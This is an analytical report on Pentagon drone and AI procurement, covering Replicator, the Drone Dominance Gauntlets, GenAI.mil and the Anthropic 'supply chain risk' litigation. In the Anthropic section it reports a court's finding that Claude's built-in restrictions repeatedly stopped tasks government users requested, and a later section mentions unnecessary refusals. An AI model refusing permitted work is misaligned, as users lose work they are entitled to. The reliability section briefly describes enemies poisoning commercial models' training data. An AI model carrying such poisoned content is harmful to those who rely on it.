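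Allen gave the example of an Army brigade commander who had taken over a unit with no modern drones and received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s through Replicator. In exercises, the commander found them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour telling the Replicator team what still needed fixing. Allen considered this a success because the brigade had gone "from zero to one", but he thought land forces probably needed ten times as many drones as Replicator had supplied.

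### Why it fell short

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Replicator had serious technical problems. In tests in California, drones failed to launch, uncrewed boats lost steering and software misidentified objects, according to a summary by the Ukrainian technology site Mezha. WJBC, an Illinois radio station, cited the same report as saying that some systems were unfinished or only concepts when officials chose them. The Switchblade cost roughly $100,000 and struggled against electronic warfare, and BlackSea's GARC boats were poorly suited to long missions.

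Kumar had already defended the failures, saying at Brookings that "they're blowing up some boats. But that's what testing is". That is a good defense of an experiment, but a weaker one for equipment due in the field that same month. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that the delays were "totally predictable" because the Pentagon had never developed weapons that fast. Hicks had said in 2024 that Replicator was not like building fighter jets before finishing the design. The Journal's report about unfinished systems casts some doubt on that claim, although choosing an immature design is less risky than mass-producing one.

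A boat with too little range for the Pacific may still be a good boat, but it was a poor match for the mission. Matching systems to the mission was the military's job as much as DIU's. At the first steering meeting, some service leaders asked for more market research before choosing systems, but the three-month schedule left little time for it.

At $100,000 each, 5,000 Switchblades would have cost $500 million, half of Replicator's budget, so price alone did not put the goal out of reach. Production was probably the bigger obstacle, because factories had to expand from a very low base. Hicks and Sherman also point to high winds and wildfires that interrupted AeroVironment's work in California in early 2025. Price would matter more in a long war, when the military might lose thousands of drones a month.

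Integration problems are the strongest evidence against relying on commercial products. The Pentagon struggled to find software that could run a mixed fleet, and without it, good drones from five companies can end up as five fleets that don't work together. The Pentagon was partly responsible for this too. Kumar said it had not settled which office would own and maintain software that all the services shared.

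Office politics added to Replicator's difficulties. The Washington Times (2025) reported turf wars inside the Pentagon and complaints from established contractors that DIU favored Silicon Valley.

### Repeating the process

Hicks's second aim got an early test in September 2024, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin chose defense against small drones as the focus of Replicator 2. The Pentagon announced its first Replicator 2 purchase more than 15 months later, in January 2026. By then Hegseth had moved Replicator 2's resources to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, a new body in charge of counter-drone work, which was to use them with DIU.

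Two of the five lessons Hicks and Sherman draw from Replicator are that change needs a push from the top and that leaders have to stay involved after the announcement. Hicks received written updates every week. Asked at Brookings about running fifty Replicators at once, Allen said the Pentagon would run out of senior attention and good program managers. He thought the services could manage five or six with less supervision, now that they were comfortable with DIU's competitions. The Pentagon could therefore repeat the process, but only a few times at once.

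In 2025 the Pentagon also moved Replicator's first phase from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command, hoping to speed it up before 2027, when US officials fear China could be ready to attack Taiwan (DroneXL, *Pentagon AI drone program faces major setbacks*, 2025). That summer, Sarah Pearson of DIU described Replicator as a "prototype effort" that DIU was handing to the services, although Hicks had promised much more than a prototype.

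In September 2026 Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new combatant command for unmanned and autonomous warfare. West is helping set it up, and his new office for unmanned systems is prototyping a new way to buy drones, according to Vincent. A permanent command could give drones the steady backing that Replicator got from Hicks personally. It is less clear how these bodies will divide the work, or how much of the buying DIU will keep.

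### The Drone Dominance Program

DIU is now running a larger and simpler effort, the Drone Dominance Program, which began in 2025 and mainly buys small one-way attack drones that fly into their targets. Its budget is $1.1 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026). The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027. If that budget covers them all, the average price is at most about $5,500, roughly a twentieth of the price of a Switchblade.

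The program has four main rounds, called "Gauntlets". In each one, companies bring drones to a military base, troops fly them on set missions, and the program publishes a ranking. Higher-ranked companies get larger orders. In the first round, the top 11 companies won orders for 1,500 to 3,000 drones each, and those that delivered early could win more. Rounds are held roughly every six months, so losing companies can return with a better or cheaper design. Skycutter, a British-Ukrainian partnership, scored highest in the first round but came fourth in the second round's long-range contest.

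Deliveries from the first round are late. Companies were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. On 25 August 2026, more than five months after the contest, the program's public tracker showed 13,440 deliveries out of 22,320 ordered, or about 60 percent. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that only three of the 11 companies had finished. One of them, Neros, won a bonus order for 2,000 more. (The Pentagon usually gives the size of the first order as about 30,000, and the two figures may count different things.)

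Roblin's main explanation is a shortage of non-Chinese parts, such as motors, batteries and chips. The program's officials expected this and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to build more parts factories. Kumar had said that Replicator's orders were too small to seriously strain supply chains, but these orders were evidently large enough to do so. Drones counted as delivered were also not necessarily ready for use. The tracker listed every drone from three of the companies as still awaiting inspection.

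The second round drew more companies and better drones. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) reports 49 companies and 79 designs in the June qualifiers. In the final, troops flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, quotes DIU's claim that all 11 types in the long-distance test reached 15 km, whereas only 24 percent of drones had reached 10 km in the first round. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, since fewer than half of the types in the final took the long-distance test, but the progress in six months is still impressive. Officials also said the new drones were cheaper but gave no prices.

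Perennial Autonomy, which is associated with the Board's former chair Eric Schmidt, won the long-range contest. It had also taken over another firm's place among the first-round winners, and in late August the tracker showed no deliveries from Perennial. Roblin notes that the company has supplied many drones to US units under other contracts, so the handover may simply have complicated the records.

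The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second-round winners. Together with the first order, that makes about 90,000. At least 110,000 are left for the remaining rounds and an extra contest for "bomber" drones, which officials planned for October 2026. The third round should start in early 2027, and the last about six months after the third ends. If deliveries are as slow as in the first round, many of the drones will probably not arrive until 2028.

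Low prices may also limit how much AI the drones carry. Allen estimated in August 2025 that a chip able to steer a $1,000 drone to a weak point on a tank would cost another $1,000, though he expected such chips to become much cheaper within two years.

Drone Dominance has already delivered far more drones than Replicator is known to have delivered by its deadline, and DIU has had a more direct role in it. But its drones are much simpler weapons. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so a drone with a range of 15 km could not cross it, though it could help troops already on the island or on a ship close to the enemy. Replicator's planners needed longer-range systems for the Pacific, and the numbers of those systems remain secret.

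## Where does buying commercial AI reach its limits?

Large AI models are a better test of the commercial-first approach than drones, because companies build them mainly for an existing civilian market. DIU has shared much of the buying with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for AI across the department. Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, told Congress in May that the CDAO, like DIU, now comes under him.

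DIU's best-known AI prototype is Thunderforge, a planning system for the headquarters that run US forces in the Pacific and Europe. In March 2025 DIU gave the lead contract to Scale AI, which grew by labeling data for AI developers, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Officers planning a large operation combine intelligence, supply figures and the positions of many units, then compare several possible plans. Thunderforge uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to help draft those plans and test them in simulations. DIU has published little about how good the plans are.

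The CDAO made the larger deals. In July 2025 it chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop agents for national security work. These were OT agreements with a ceiling of $200 million each, or $800 million in total, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Albon noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) that the Pentagon did not say which missions the work would support. The results are hard to judge without knowing the missions.

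The most visible product is GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial chatbots for sensitive but unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. In May, Michael counted 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts over five months, an average of about two prompts per user per week, although many people joined partway through. By July the site had almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). For classified networks, the Pentagon announced separate agreements with eight American companies around the start of May.

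### The case for buying

Companies invested over $250 billion in AI in 2024, more than 250 times DIU's annual budget. DIU is only a small part of the Pentagon, but no military program has a budget close to that size. Industry also produced nearly 90 percent of that year's most notable models. GAO cites Stanford research that the computing power used to train such models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 4,000-fold during a traditional five-year development program, and a model the Pentagon designed at the start would be far out of date by the end.

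The companies also have the technical experts needed to build AI. Officials at all five agencies that GAO studied said they had trouble getting access to such experts, including data scientists and software engineers. This is a strong argument against building a large model in-house, but a lack of experts can also make buying one harder. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled even to write criteria for choosing a vendor.

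Michael's best example of the benefits comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. An operations order for a corps can exceed 2,000 pages and used to take six to nine months to write. With GenAI.mil, nine writers produced one for an exercise in six weeks. Michael was promoting his own platform and gave no measure of the order's quality, but saving that much time would be valuable even if officers had to correct much of the order.

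Some critics think the Pentagon still buys too little commercial AI, and too slowly. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in the use of OTs and similar tools, months after Hegseth had told officials to prefer them for software. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the product in February, but staff could not use it until the end of August. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home could replace four hours on government systems. For this official, the main limit was the Pentagon's own networks, where GenAI.mil could not connect a model to the official's other programs or inbox.

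### Tasks with no civilian customers

No civilian company needs software that picks out targets for an infantry fighting vehicle. The Army wants such software for its planned XM-30, and officials told GAO that they had received proposals priced at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licenses for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the cost of the vehicles. Because the software has no civilian customers, the Army had no market price to compare the proposals with. It rejected them and is looking for a cheaper arrangement.

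Supporters of buying commercial AI can reply that only part of such a system is military. Civilian companies already make software that recognizes objects in images, and the military can pay to train it to recognize tanks and missile launchers. Maven, a program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, uses vendors' software in roughly this way to find possible targets in imagery. People then assess those targets.

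But the Pentagon still has to define requirements and measure vendors' performance itself, and this work grows as tasks become less like civilian ones. It first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted results quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts.

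### Anthropic and the right to refuse

A company that sells to the military can also set conditions. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused.

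On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. This was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
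| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another vendor, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

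In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit split 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed. He rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

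The law requires an agency to show that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon had an obvious alternative, which was not to buy the model (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The Pentagon's concern extended beyond its own purchases because its contractors had also built Claude into systems it used.

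The exclusion under the second law was therefore still in force in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed several panels that sided with the executive branch.

Michael holds that the military must be able to use software for every lawful purpose. Commanders have good reason to want this, since they cannot stop an operation to negotiate with a supplier. But Anthropic's supporters in court included former service secretaries and retired senior officers, as well as employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The technology trade group CCIA made a more practical objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. DIU depends on attracting companies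 that can do without military business. Some may now stay away if a disagreement over terms could also mean losing work with other defense contractors.

An "any lawful use" clause removes contractual restrictions on lawful uses, but the model may still refuse a request because of how the company trained it. The clause also cannot make a company renew its contract. Google let its Maven contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018, though it now supplies GenAI.mil.

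### Reliability in combat

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made one of the broadest arguments against military use of commercial models in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They thought policymakers were too focused on whether AI might help someone build a biological weapon, and were neglecting its existing use in surveillance and targeting. Companies train their models on more public data than anyone can fully check, including personal information. An enemy could plant misleading material in that data or use the model to learn about people who appear in it. The three therefore wanted to keep military AI separate from commercial models.

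If the military separated itself completely from commercial AI, it would lose most of the investment that makes the models useful. The Pentagon has since done the opposite by putting commercial models on its classified networks. A secure network can protect the military's own prompts and files, but it cannot remove anything harmful that a model has already learned.

Ordinary performance is also difficult to test. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet. Disaster officials who used AI to assess damage from aerial images found that it struggled to distinguish between types of housing, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training data. A military system would have the same problem in an unfamiliar country, and an enemy would also be trying to deceive it.

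The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. Based on figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its authorized civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 in a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of the staff cuts. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

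GAO found that the changes streamlined some of the office's work but left the remaining staff with more than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the office was created because earlier weapons had failed in embarrassing and sometimes deadly ways. The cuts matter most for AI inside weapons, because a chatbot for desk work would probably never have been on the oversight list.

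Supporters of faster buying can argue that frequent trials with troops find more problems than one large test at the end. GAO partly agrees. In December 2025 it recommended repeated testing with continuous feedback from users, but it also wanted testers involved from the planning stage onward, which takes more testers. Maven tried a cheaper method, giving several vendors small contracts and comparing their products before committing to a larger purchase.

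### Depending on one supplier

In September 2026 Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had signed agreements with four AI companies more than a year earlier, but these evidently did not give it a ready alternative, because its classified systems still depended on Claude.

The replacement went fairly well. By 10 September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, including all of the work on Palantir's Maven software. Michael said that users there liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. However, the 180 days had run out on 2 September, and about a tenth of the work still had not moved. Six months is quick for the Pentagon, but it would be a long wait during a war.

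Data can also tie a buyer to a supplier. Disaster officials could not share an AI system's damage assessments with other agencies because they had not obtained the rights to do so when they signed the contract. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training. Some experienced buyers told GAO that owning the data mattered more than owning the algorithm.

Prices can rise too. Officials testing models for civilian agencies said new versions often cost much more, and they wanted to know whether the improvement was worth it. Building a custom system would not necessarily avoid these problems, since the military has long depended on traditional contractors that control the designs of its weapons. Commercial AI has several strong suppliers, but the Pentagon benefits from this only if it keeps more than one of them ready to use.

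### Contracts that are harder to follow

The OT agreements that attract technology companies also leave less of a public record. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that they allow less oversight of a contractor's costs than standard contracts do. The Pentagon's best reply is that the flexibility matters most for prototypes, and that many programs switch to standard contracts for production. But the Pentagon cannot say how often prototypes lead to standard contracts. It records when a prototype leads to a production OT, but has no process for recording when one leads to a standard contract, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Finds DOD Lacks Data to Assess Effectiveness*.

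The Pentagon is also poor at learning from its purchases. In April 2026 GAO reported that the department did not require officials to record what they learned from buying AI, so each office had to work out for itself which contract terms to ask for. The Pentagon agreed to fix this.

### Principles and guidelines

The Board tried to set conditions on military AI before any of these deals. In 2019 it proposed that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the Pentagon adopted a version of these principles in February 2020. "Traceable" means that staff can understand how a system was developed and how it works, and "governable" means that people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. In 2021 DIU turned the principles into guidelines for its own projects, with questions for each stage. Before development, for example, a team had to define the task,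 decide how to measure success, and name someone who could reverse the system's changes if it failed.

Hegseth does not appear to have formally withdrawn the principles, but his January 2026 order gave officials a different priority, and it is unclear how much DIU still uses its guidelines. The principles and guidelines were internal policies, which the Pentagon can reinterpret or drop on its own, but it needs a vendor's consent to change a restriction in the vendor's contract. This helps explain why Anthropic would not give up its two prohibitions in exchange for a promise to follow the law, and why Hegseth would not accept them.

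### Between building and buying

The Pentagon can avoid some of these problems by paying a company to adapt a commercial model, as OpenAI did with its custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, rather than building a large model from scratch. Further training on military documents could improve the model's answers and reduce unnecessary refusals. But the company would still control the underlying model, and the Pentagon might have to repeat the training and testing each time it moved to a new version.

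An open-weight model gives the buyer more control. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and the Pentagon can run a copy on its own computers. The developer cannot withdraw or change that copy, so testers can study a fixed version for as long as they need. But the Pentagon has to provide the hardware and engineers, and would probably have to accept a somewhat less capable model. An enemy can also download the weights and search them for weaknesses.

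The remaining option is for a government team to connect models from several suppliers to the military's data and replace them as better ones appear. Maven comes closest to this, with computer scientists, testers, security specialists and product managers working together. Such a team could also use adapted and open-weight models, and it would be the best protection against losing a supplier. But it would need the kind of people that agencies told GAO they could not find, and that the Board urged the Pentagon in 2019 to hire.
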